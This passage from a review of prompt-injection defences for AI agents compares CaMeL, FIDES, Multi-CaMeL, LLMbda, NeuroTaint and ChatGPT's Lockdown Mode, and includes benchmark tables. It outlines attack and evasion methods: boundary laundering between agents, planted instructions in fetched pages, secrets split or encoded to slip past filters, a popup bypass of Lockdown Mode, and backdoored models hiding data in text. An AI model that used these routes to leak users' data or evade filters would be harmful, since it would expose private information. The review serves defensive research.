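| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with labels and policies | 0 | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
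| FIDES, policies off | 21 | 63.5 | 50.0 | 65.0 | 63.8 |
| FIDES, policies on | 0 | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

The policies stopped the attacks in both systems. Hiding untrusted text let FIDES complete about eight percentage points more of the tasks, on average, than the ordinary agent under the same policies. FIDES did worse only on travel tasks, where the policies rarely interfered with the ordinary agent and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, the average lead grew to 16 points, and FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

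The zero in the table depends on a manual review. AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with policies. Costa and colleagues discounted cases in which the software had blocked the action, the policies allowed it, or the attack had changed only the text of an answer. A changed answer can still harm a person who relies on it. The researchers also marked a type of data as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, whereas a company would have to choose its labels without knowing which data future attacks would use.

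Both models are old, but Microsoft has since turned the research into a product. It added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, in May, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026).

### CaMeL on the banking tasks

Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each, with its policies off and on. They compared it with Randori, an agent they wrote in LLMbda, their own small programming language for agents. Randori also tracks labels, but its planner can specify in advance that a particular piece of outside data counts as trusted. The LLMbda paper calls this endorsement. Some of the attacked CaMeL runs did not finish, so the totals differ.

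| System | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | GPT-5.2 | 66.7% | 71.1% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, policies on | GPT-5.2 | 37.5% | 30.0% | 0 of 231 |
| Randori | GPT-5.2 | 75.0% | 65.0% | 2 of 432 |
| CaMeL, policies off | MiMo-v2.5 | 70.8% | 72.2% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, policies on | MiMo-v2.5 | 37.5% | 41.5% | 0 of 357 |
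| Randori | MiMo-v2.5 | 64.6% | 59.5% | 0 of 432 |

With only 16 tasks, the margins of error without an attack are about 20 percentage points or more in each direction, so the differences between Randori and CaMeL without policies may be due to chance. The loss from turning on CaMeL's policies is larger and appeared with both models. Many banking tasks require using outside data to decide a payment, which strict policies forbid.

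Most of the protection came from writing the program first. In 97 of the 144 pairs of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the program for the user's task would never contain, such as a payment during a request to summarise recent transactions. Garby and colleagues point out that the two-model design generally defeats such attacks without any labels. Policies matter in the other 47 pairs, where the program already contains the kind of action the attacker wants.

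Even the first group had exceptions. One task is to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In two runs without policies, CaMeL's planner wrote a program that could call any of the tools, depending on the file's contents. An attacker who controlled the file could then choose the action despite the separation between planning and reading.

### Several agents: Multi-CaMeL

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when agents pass work to each other. If one agent pastes its summary of a hostile email into a request to a second agent, the second agent's planner treats the whole request as its user's instructions.

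Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In their demonstration, three agents each ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2, and a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack. A planted entry in the database made the last agent also email the applicants' details to an outsider. The first two agents followed their programs correctly. The researchers also proved that, under mild assumptions, any hierarchy of two or more such agents has this weakness if one of its tools returns untrusted data.

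Their fix, Multi-CaMeL, splits each request that one agent sends to another into an instruction and a set of named values. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so data from emails or databases must be sent as named values. These values keep a record of where they came from, and the receiving planner can use them without reading them.

To test this, they divided AgentDojo's tools among several specialised agents under a coordinator. The table shows the percentage of 949 attacks that succeeded against each model and includes the missing comparison between CaMeL and undefended agents.

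| Model | No defence | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Every attack that got past the individual CaMeL agents used boundary laundering. The researchers had switched off all data policies, so the results measure only whether attackers could change the agents' programs.

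GPT-5.5 resisted all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks without any defence, so they can no longer show whether CaMeL makes that model safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating the model as immune, and cite a large public contest in which attacks succeeded against every leading model tested. The argument for using CaMeL with such models is that its protection doesn't depend on the model recognising an attack.

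However, on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents complete together, adding CaMeL to each agent lowered the completion rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models. The loss was 13.4 points for the two strongest, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Multi-CaMeL lowered the rate by another 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for those two.

Multi-CaMeL works only when the agents form a tree, where each agent takes requests from a single parent. Agents that share a memory or message each other freely would need further rules.

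### Dependencies that CaMeL's tracking misses

CaMeL's interpreter can fail to label a value as secret when secret data causes a program to skip a step. Garby and colleagues found this flaw, which computer scientists had described in other systems in the 1970s. Suppose a program sets a public note to "yes" and changes it to "no" only if a secret contract price is below a million. If the program makes the change, the interpreter labels the note secret. Otherwise, the note stays "yes" and keeps its public label, even though it now reveals that the price is at least a million. The program can then use the note in a message to anyone.

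LLMbda handles this by stopping a program that tries to change public data because of a secret. The program in the example would stop if the price were below a million. An outsider might notice that it had stopped and learn one bit about the price.

The LLMbda paper describes another leak outside the interpreter. When a program fails, CaMeL has the planner write a new one, and the loop that manages these attempts doesn't track labels. Whether a policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so every retry can reveal another bit. CaMeL tries to limit this leak by censoring what the planner receives, but offers no formal guarantee. Randori avoids the problem by trying out programs on simulated data until one works, and only then using the real tools.

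Peters-Gill and colleagues accept both criticisms. Multi-CaMeL avoids the second leak because it doesn't retry failed programs. It still has the first because it extends the same interpreter, and the researchers list a sounder tracker as future work. Garby and colleagues also report that CaMeL treats an untrusted value as trusted once a program inserts it into a longer text. Peters-Gill and colleagues don't discuss this flaw in their reply, although Multi-CaMeL relies on recognising outside data inside an instruction.

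An outsider would have trouble deliberately exploiting a skipped step, because the planner writes the program without reading the outsider's text and so would produce the faulty pattern only by accident. The flaw is still a good reason not to treat CaMeL's tracking as proof that no secret has escaped.

### What LLMbda proves

LLMbda's main theorem covers every program in the language, including programs that a model writes while the agent runs. It is a form of noninterference that accounts for randomness and for programs that never finish. Secret data can affect whether a program finishes, but it cannot otherwise change the probabilities of what an outsider sees.

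This rule takes the higher of the two probabilities for each visible result and requires that they total no more than 100%. Suppose a high contract price makes the assistant reply "yes" 60% of the time and otherwise never finish, while a low price makes it reply "yes" 50% of the time and "no" 40% of the time. The higher probabilities are 60% for "yes" and 40% for "no", which total 100%, so the theorem allows this difference. If the low price made it reply "no" 50% of the time, the total would be 110%, and the program would break the rule.

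The proofs are in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. They cover the interpreter that runs Randori rather than a simplified model, so they apply to the system in use. They assume that the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and put a check on every sensitive tool. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data, but a separate theorem shows that it cannot weaken the protection of secrets.

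### Influence without copied text

An email can change what an assistant does without any of the email's words appearing in the result. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which checks the records of completed runs for this influence. It first compares the text of an action with the untrusted sources, allowing for paraphrase. If it finds no match, it asks a language model whether the agent would have taken the same action if neutral text had replaced the source.

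Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint and FIDES on 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Untrusted text influenced a sensitive action in 200 of the scenarios. NeuroTaint detected 187 of these and raised 16 false alarms, while FIDES detected 108 and raised 106 false alarms. Of the 40 cases that depended mainly on indirect influence, NeuroTaint detected 37 and FIDES detected 17.

The comparison is a poor measure of how well FIDES prevents attacks. In the published design, a tool call takes the label of everything the planner has read, whether or not the call repeats any of it. An action the planner chose after reading a hostile page would count as untrusted, and the integrity policy would block it. Cai and colleagues instead used FIDES to detect known paths between sources and tools. It raised no alarms in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses. This may reflect how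 they connected FIDES to those frameworks. They also designed the benchmark around the kinds of influence that NeuroTaint looks for.

FIDES raises false alarms because it assumes that anything the planner has read might have influenced its next action, which is cautious but often wrong. NeuroTaint estimates whether the influence was real, so it is more precise but gives no guarantee. It also runs only after the assistant has acted, so it cannot stop an email from being sent. Cai and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary.

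Labels that exist only while an agent is running are lost when it stops. Unless the software saves them with the agent's notes, a stranger's claim in those notes comes back in a later session with no sign of where it came from.

### False content

None of these designs can detect a false statement in an email. If the supplier's email gives a false delivery date, the quarantined model will report it, and every label will be correct. An attacker can also make the quarantined model leave something out of a summary. The software could refuse to pass on any untrusted text, but then Anna could not get summaries of her email.

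Both successful attacks on Randori combined the same task with the same attack. The user asked the agent to pay a bill according to a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a false payment request. The planner had endorsed the file in advance, so the payment went through. Without endorsement, the agent would have refused to pay the attacker, but it would also have refused to pay the genuine bill. According to Garby and colleagues, CaMeL's designers encountered the same case in their own tests and placed it outside the threats CaMeL is meant to stop.

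### Someone has to write the policies

The software can enforce a rule about contract prices only if someone has written the rule and labelled the prices. FIDES can use an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, but Anna may have shared the email more widely since. Costa and colleagues suggest that a company might upgrade a document to "trusted" after an injection filter has passed it, but they warn that relying on such filters can weaken the guarantee. The adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues got past most of the filters they tested.

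*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) reviews systems that use models to derive policies from a user's request, a company's documents or a person's past choices. These systems could save a lot of work, but if the model misreads a document, the software will reliably enforce the wrong rule.

### Plans that depend on what the assistant reads

A planner that cannot read the emails has to plan for whatever they might require. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of CaMeL's failures happened because the planner had committed to a program too early. An ordinary agent can read a result and then search somewhere else, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already has a branch for that case. The planner also needs the format of each tool's results in advance, so the researchers added it to every tool's description.

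How much this matters depends on the work. Costa and colleagues judged that the right steps depend on what the agent reads in only 5% of AgentDojo's office tasks, but in about 43% of its Slack tasks and 44% of its banking tasks. If Anna says, "Do what the site manager asks in his last email," the email is effectively the plan. The assistant can choose from a short list of permitted actions, ask Anna to approve what it finds, or trust the email. If it trusts the email, anyone who takes over the site manager's account can instruct the assistant.

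### An altered planner

Both designs guard against hostile text but assume the models themselves can be trusted. Costa and colleagues state this assumption explicitly. An attacker who had altered a model's weights, as in TrojanStego, would not need to plant hostile text in an email to make the model leak data.

Labels would still help if the quarantined model alone were altered. The model could hide a contract price in the wording of a letter, but the software labels the letter according to what the model read, regardless of how the text looks. A policy that checks recipients would then stop the letter from reaching anyone who isn't allowed to see the contract.

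An altered planner is more dangerous, because the system treats its decisions as Anna's. Even without a hostile email, it could write a program that looks up the contract prices and sends them to a stranger. The integrity policy would allow this, because the system trusted everything that led to the action. Only the confidentiality policy could block it, by checking whether the stranger may read the prices. Garby and colleagues argue that in LLMbda, even a fully compromised planner can do only what the tools' own checks permit, as long as it isn't allowed to endorse data. In CaMeL, such a planner could deliberately write a program that makes the interpreter lose track of the secret.

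## Closing or checking the ways out: Lockdown Mode and two experiments

CaMeL and FIDES use labels to decide what may leave, so someone has to label the data and write the policies. Two blunter controls, closing a path out of the system and inspecting whatever passes through it, need no labels. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT closes paths. Two experiments from early 2026 compared both kinds of control with defences that depend on the model.

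### What Lockdown Mode switches off

OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode on 13 February 2026 for large organisations, schools and hospitals, and began offering it to personal accounts on 4 June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as an optional setting for a small group of people with high security needs, such as executives and security teams.

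With Lockdown Mode on, ChatGPT cannot open live web pages and may not show pictures in ordinary answers. Agent Mode stops working, and so does Deep Research, the feature that ShadowLeak exploited. Users cannot give code from Canvas, ChatGPT's editor, access to the network. ChatGPT cannot download files to analyse, but users can still upload their own.

ChatGPT can still read web pages, but only copies that OpenAI has already stored. If a hostile file leads ChatGPT to request a web address that contains Anna's contract price, the request stays within OpenAI's network and doesn't reach the attacker's server.

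Under OpenAI's rule on public addresses, a site's owner can still learn something from which page an agent opens. Stored copies also prevent this, because the owner sees no request. However, Anna's search results may be out of date or missing.

Willison (2026), in *OpenAI Help*, welcomed Lockdown Mode because it removes one condition of the lethal trifecta, external communication, without asking an AI system to judge what is safe. He also inferred that ChatGPT's default settings do not robustly protect against a determined attacker. Rehberger's objections to the public-address rule support that inference. Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, wrote that the mode is not for everyone, but is worth the lost functions for people at elevated risk.

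### What it leaves open

OpenAI's help page *Lockdown Mode* states that the setting does not affect network access in Codex, the company's coding assistant. Developers can give Codex access to the web, optionally limited by an allow-list, and the settings screen labels this access "Elevated Risk". Someone who turns on Lockdown Mode to protect a confidential project could still lose data through Codex. The mode also does not change ChatGPT's memory, file uploads or conversation sharing.

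Apps connect ChatGPT to other services, such as a mailbox or a company's chat. On personal accounts, Lockdown Mode blocks ChatGPT from accessing these services live or making changes in them when doing so conflicts with the mode's protections. In company-managed workspaces, it does not automatically disable every app, because some work depends on them. Administrators choose which apps and actions to allow. Lockdown Mode may therefore leave more ways for data to leak from an employee's account than from a free personal account.

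OpenAI advises administrators to rate each action by its risk of leaking data:

| Action | Risk |
|---|---|
| Reading from or writing to an app the company doesn't trust | High |
| Writing to a trusted app when outsiders might see the result | High |
| Writing to a trusted app when only trusted people see the result | Medium |
| Reading from a trusted app | Medium, but lower than writing |
| Reading from an index that administrators manage | Medium |

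The list has no low rating. For trusted apps, the risk depends mostly on who can observe the action. Reading Anna's calendar changes nothing that an outsider could see, although it puts private data within reach of an attack. Posting in a channel that suppliers can read could reveal a contract price to them. OpenAI advises administrators not to enable an action unless they can confirm that its result stays hidden from an attacker.

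Administrators may find the risk of an action hard to judge. PromptArmor's attack on Copilot Cowork leaked data through images in a message that only the user could see. An administrator using OpenAI's list could easily have rated sending such a message as medium risk.

Lockdown Mode does not keep planted instructions out of the context. OpenAI warns that an instruction in a stored web page or an uploaded file can still change ChatGPT's behaviour or make its answer wrong. OpenAI also does not guarantee that Lockdown Mode will prevent data leaks. The remaining risks it lists are enabled apps, unforeseen combinations of features and newly discovered techniques.

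### Paths that OpenAI had missed

A company has to know that a path exists before it can close it. Check Point Research found that the isolated environment in which ChatGPT runs code had an unintended connection to the internet, which could have leaked a user's messages and uploaded files. According to Check Point's *When AI Trust Breaks*, OpenAI had already found the underlying problem and finished repairing it on 20 February 2026, a week after it announced Lockdown Mode. Nothing indicated that anyone had misused it.

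In November, Check Point disclosed a way around Lockdown Mode. ChatGPT can preview web pages inside the chat. These pages can run code, so OpenAI put them in a sandbox that blocks outside connections unless the user agrees. The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026) explains that ChatGPT intercepted direct attempts to open new windows, but the sandbox's permissions allowed popups that escaped its restrictions. A popup could then send chat messages to an attacker, and in the desktop app this required no click.

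OpenAI fixed the flaw on its own servers on 18 September, according to TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment*. Brinsa (2026), in *ChatGPT Locked the Doors and Left a Window Open*, points out that ChatGPT gained these previews in February, the month OpenAI announced Lockdown Mode, and that they were not on the published list of features the mode restricts. OpenAI has to check every new feature that could make a request, including one that seems only to display something.

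### Warnings in the prompt and rules on the network

In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured leaks by recording an agent's network requests. They built the agent on Qwen2.5 7B, a small model, and placed a secret in its context. When the user asked for a summary of a web page, the agent's software automatically fetched the page and added its title, description and text to the context. One of these contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside server.

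The experiment tested four places for the instruction, two routes to the page, and two ways for the agent to send the secret, either whole or in four pieces. Each of the 16 combinations had 30 runs. At least one request reached the attacker's server in 423 of the 480 runs, or 88%. No requests reached it in 120 runs with harmless pages.

In 95% of the successful attacks, the agent gave the user a harmless answer but leaked the secret through a tool call. A filter that checked only the answer would have missed those leaks, so an output filter on an agent has to check its tool calls too.

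The researchers then tested defences on one combination, in which the page's text contained the instruction and the agent sent the secret whole.

| Defence | Agent tried to send (%) | Request reached the server (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Warning in the standing instructions | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Delimiters around outside text | 100 | 100 |
| Warning and delimiters | 56.7 | 56.7 |
| Allow-list of domains | 100 | 0 |
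| Rules against suspicious addresses | 83.3 | 0 |
| Keyword filter on addresses | 23.3 | 0 |
| Filter for random-looking strings | 0 | 0 |
| All of these | 0 | 0 |

With the allow-list, the planted instruction misled the model every time, but no request got through. The set-up nearly guaranteed this result, because the researchers chose a destination that was clearly not on the list. They did not test a listed service that passes data on, which is how data got out of Copilot through Teams and Bing, though they acknowledge that attackers can use trusted sites this way. The test of the rules against suspicious addresses was also easy, because the rules blocked certain words and the study's example addresses contain one of them.

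The results for the two content filters are difficult to explain. A filter that acts only when the agent makes a request should not affect how often the agent tries, but attempts fell to 23.3% with one filter and to zero with the other. Lan and colleagues suggest that the keyword filter triggered so rarely because the model sometimes reformatted the secret. But a reformatted secret should then have reached the server, and none did. They also suggest that the model avoided random-looking strings because the second filter was active, but do not explain how the model could have known about it.

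Splitting the secret made individual requests look less suspicious. The first request contained recognisable secret data in 96.7% of runs when the agent was told to send the secret whole, but in only 26.3% when it was told to send four pieces. Splitting also made the attack less reliable, apparently because the small model had trouble with the longer instructions. At least one request reached the server in 77% of runs, down from 99%.

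Lan and colleagues conclude that splitting gets past simple scanners, but they tested their scanners only on whole secrets. They also don't report how often all four pieces arrived, which an attacker would need to obtain the full secret. One of their figures must also be wrong. For split secrets, they report finding data in the first three requests less often than in the first request alone, which is impossible under their own definition.

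The conclusion is still plausible, since a four-character fragment is hard to recognize as part of anything. A scanner would have to compare requests across a whole session to detect the pattern. The researchers recommend this comparison and a limit on the number of requests. An allow-list doesn't need the comparison because it blocks each piece for the same reason it would block the whole.

The attack rates themselves are weak evidence about current products, because the secret was in plain view, the standing instructions were minimal, and the model was small. The researchers argue that stronger models could be more vulnerable because they follow instructions more reliably. But the newer models ignored every real attack replayed from GitHub, which is evidence against this argument, at least for crude, fixed attacks like the ones here.

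### A filter for known secrets

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, published in April 2026, tests defenses for passwords and similar secrets. Most of its researchers work for Swept AI, which sells this kind of testing, and the paper recommends the company's tools.

The researchers put three invented secrets, such as an access token, into a chatbot's standing instructions. A second AI system played the attacker in the role of the chatbot's user, so this was not indirect prompt injection. It sent ten messages per round, kept the five that had revealed most, and rewrote them using what it had learned from the replies. It also tried new approaches. Both sides ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters off.

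A program scored each reply from 0 to 1. Revealing a secret added 0.30 to the score, revealing the chatbot's name added 0.10, and each run of seven or more words copied from the instructions added 0.05. The study covered nine configurations and more than 20,000 attacks. One configuration had no defence and failed at once. The table shows how long seven others lasted, in tests of up to 500 rounds, before a reply scored at least 0.9.

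| Defence | Rounds before a score of 0.9 |
|---|---|
| Pattern check and AI classifier on the user's message | 39 |
| Security rules in the standing instructions | 49 |
| Delimiters around the user's message | 84 |
| Statement that the developer's instructions take priority | 247 |
| Security rules at the start and end of the instructions | 277 |
| Output filter | Never |
| All defences together | Never |

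Most of these defences had looked strong in a first test of 25 rounds. With security rules at the start and end of the instructions, the worst score in that test was 0.05. In the longer tests, scores stayed near zero for many rounds and then jumped to 0.9 or more in a single round. A company that tests its chatbot for an afternoon could easily stop before the jump.

The output filter was a short program that blocked any reply containing text from the standing instructions. The researchers ran it three more times for 500 rounds, alone and with the other defences, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, though six runs of 5,000 attacks, as the paper describes them, would make 30,000. No user's message could change what the filter blocked, because the filter contained no model and did not read the message.

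The ninth configuration had every defence except the output filter. It leaked in 23 of 5,000 attacks, with a worst score of 0.10. Leaking even one secret would have scored 0.30, so the combined defences kept all three secrets from getting out in a form that the program recognised. This configuration was run only once.

The researchers also attacked undefended chatbots with their normal safety settings on. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro revealed all three secrets within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also revealed all three, but it took 300 rounds to reach its worst score.

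### Why the zero covers only known strings

The filter and the scoring program both looked for exact copies of the same text. The filter would block any reply that the scoring program would count as a leak, so barring a programming error, the result had to be zero. A reply that contained the access token in Base64 or spelled it out one character at a time could have passed the filter without being counted as a leak. The researchers acknowledge that both programs miss encoded and reworded secrets.

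This also limits what the adaptive attacker could discover. The attacker kept the messages with the highest scores, but a message that produced an encoded secret would have been scored as a failure, so the scores would not have led the attacker to develop it. The 15,000 attacks are good evidence that a simple program reliably blocks exact copies, but they do not show how often a secret got out in another form.

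Secrets can affect even text that has nothing to do with them. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, gave the small model Qwen3-8B a four-digit PIN, told it to keep the PIN secret and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN, its digits in another order or a number that differed from it in one digit. The PIN still slightly changed the probabilities of the other numbers. The researchers compared how likely the remaining lists were under different PINs and identified 24 of 50 PINs exactly, using about 20 lists for each, whereas a random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of being right.

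Such an observer needs the model's weights and must know approximately what its instructions say. The method worked much less well on two other small models, recovering one of six PINs from one and none of six from the other. It also failed when the model had little freedom in its answer, as with numbers from 1 to 10. The experiment is far from an attack on a commercial assistant, but no filter that compares strings could have stopped the leak.

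A password is safest outside the model's context. Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found that 296 of 363 models revealed a random code from their standing instructions at least once. Of the other 67, the researchers had dropped 17, and 50 were still pending. Like the Swept AI researchers, they advise developers to keep secrets out of these instructions. A separate program can hold the password and log in for the assistant, so the model never receives it.

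Anna's assistant cannot treat her mailbox this way, because it has to read the emails to be useful. Filtering its output against a list of forbidden strings doesn't work either. If the filter blocked every sentence from the mailbox, the assistant could not quote an email to Anna or confirm an order to a supplier. If it blocked only the contract prices, a hostile email could still lead the model to write that one bid was a tenth lower than another. Whether a sentence may leave also depends on who receives it, which the labels in FIDES record but a list of strings doesn't.

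*An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (2026) points out a broader gap in ordinary scanners, which check whether text is forbidden or contains a known secret, but not whether harmless-looking text carries hidden data. TrojanStego's letters would get past these scanners.

### Closing a path compared with inspecting it

Closing a path gives a stronger guarantee than inspecting what passes through it, because if no request reaches an attacker's server, it doesn't matter whether the data is whole, split, encoded or hidden in the choice of a page. Inspection stops only what the inspector can recognise. It also shares the main weakness of closing paths, which is that data can still leave by any path not covered. For example, a filter on ChatGPT's answers would not have checked what the popup sent.

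Inspection disrupts users less. Anna would hardly notice a filter that blocks three access tokens, but she would immediately notice if her assistant could no longer open live pages. But Lan and colleagues did not count the legitimate requests that their allow-list would block, and the Swept AI study did not test how many ordinary replies its filter would stop.

Both approaches need upkeep. Closing the ways out requires reviewing each new feature and each service on the allow-list, while inspecting the output requires adding every new password to the filter's list and every new encoding to its rules. A short list of passwords is easy to maintain, but there are too many ways to reword a contract to list them all.

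Some controls combine the two. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), which studies models altered to leak data through their tools, recommends using an allow-list with quotas on how much each tool may send, and checking outgoing requests for long, unreadable strings. It also recommends separating the tools that read private memory from those that send data, so that one task cannot use both without explicit permission. Anna could then search the live web for cranes, and the software would block live searches only in tasks that involve her private data.

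Lockdown Mode offers a manual version of this, since users can turn it off for a single chat. Anna could leave it on while she works with contracts and turn it off to compare public prices. But the mode doesn't change ChatGPT's memory, so if she uses memory, the unlocked chat may still contain details from her earlier work.
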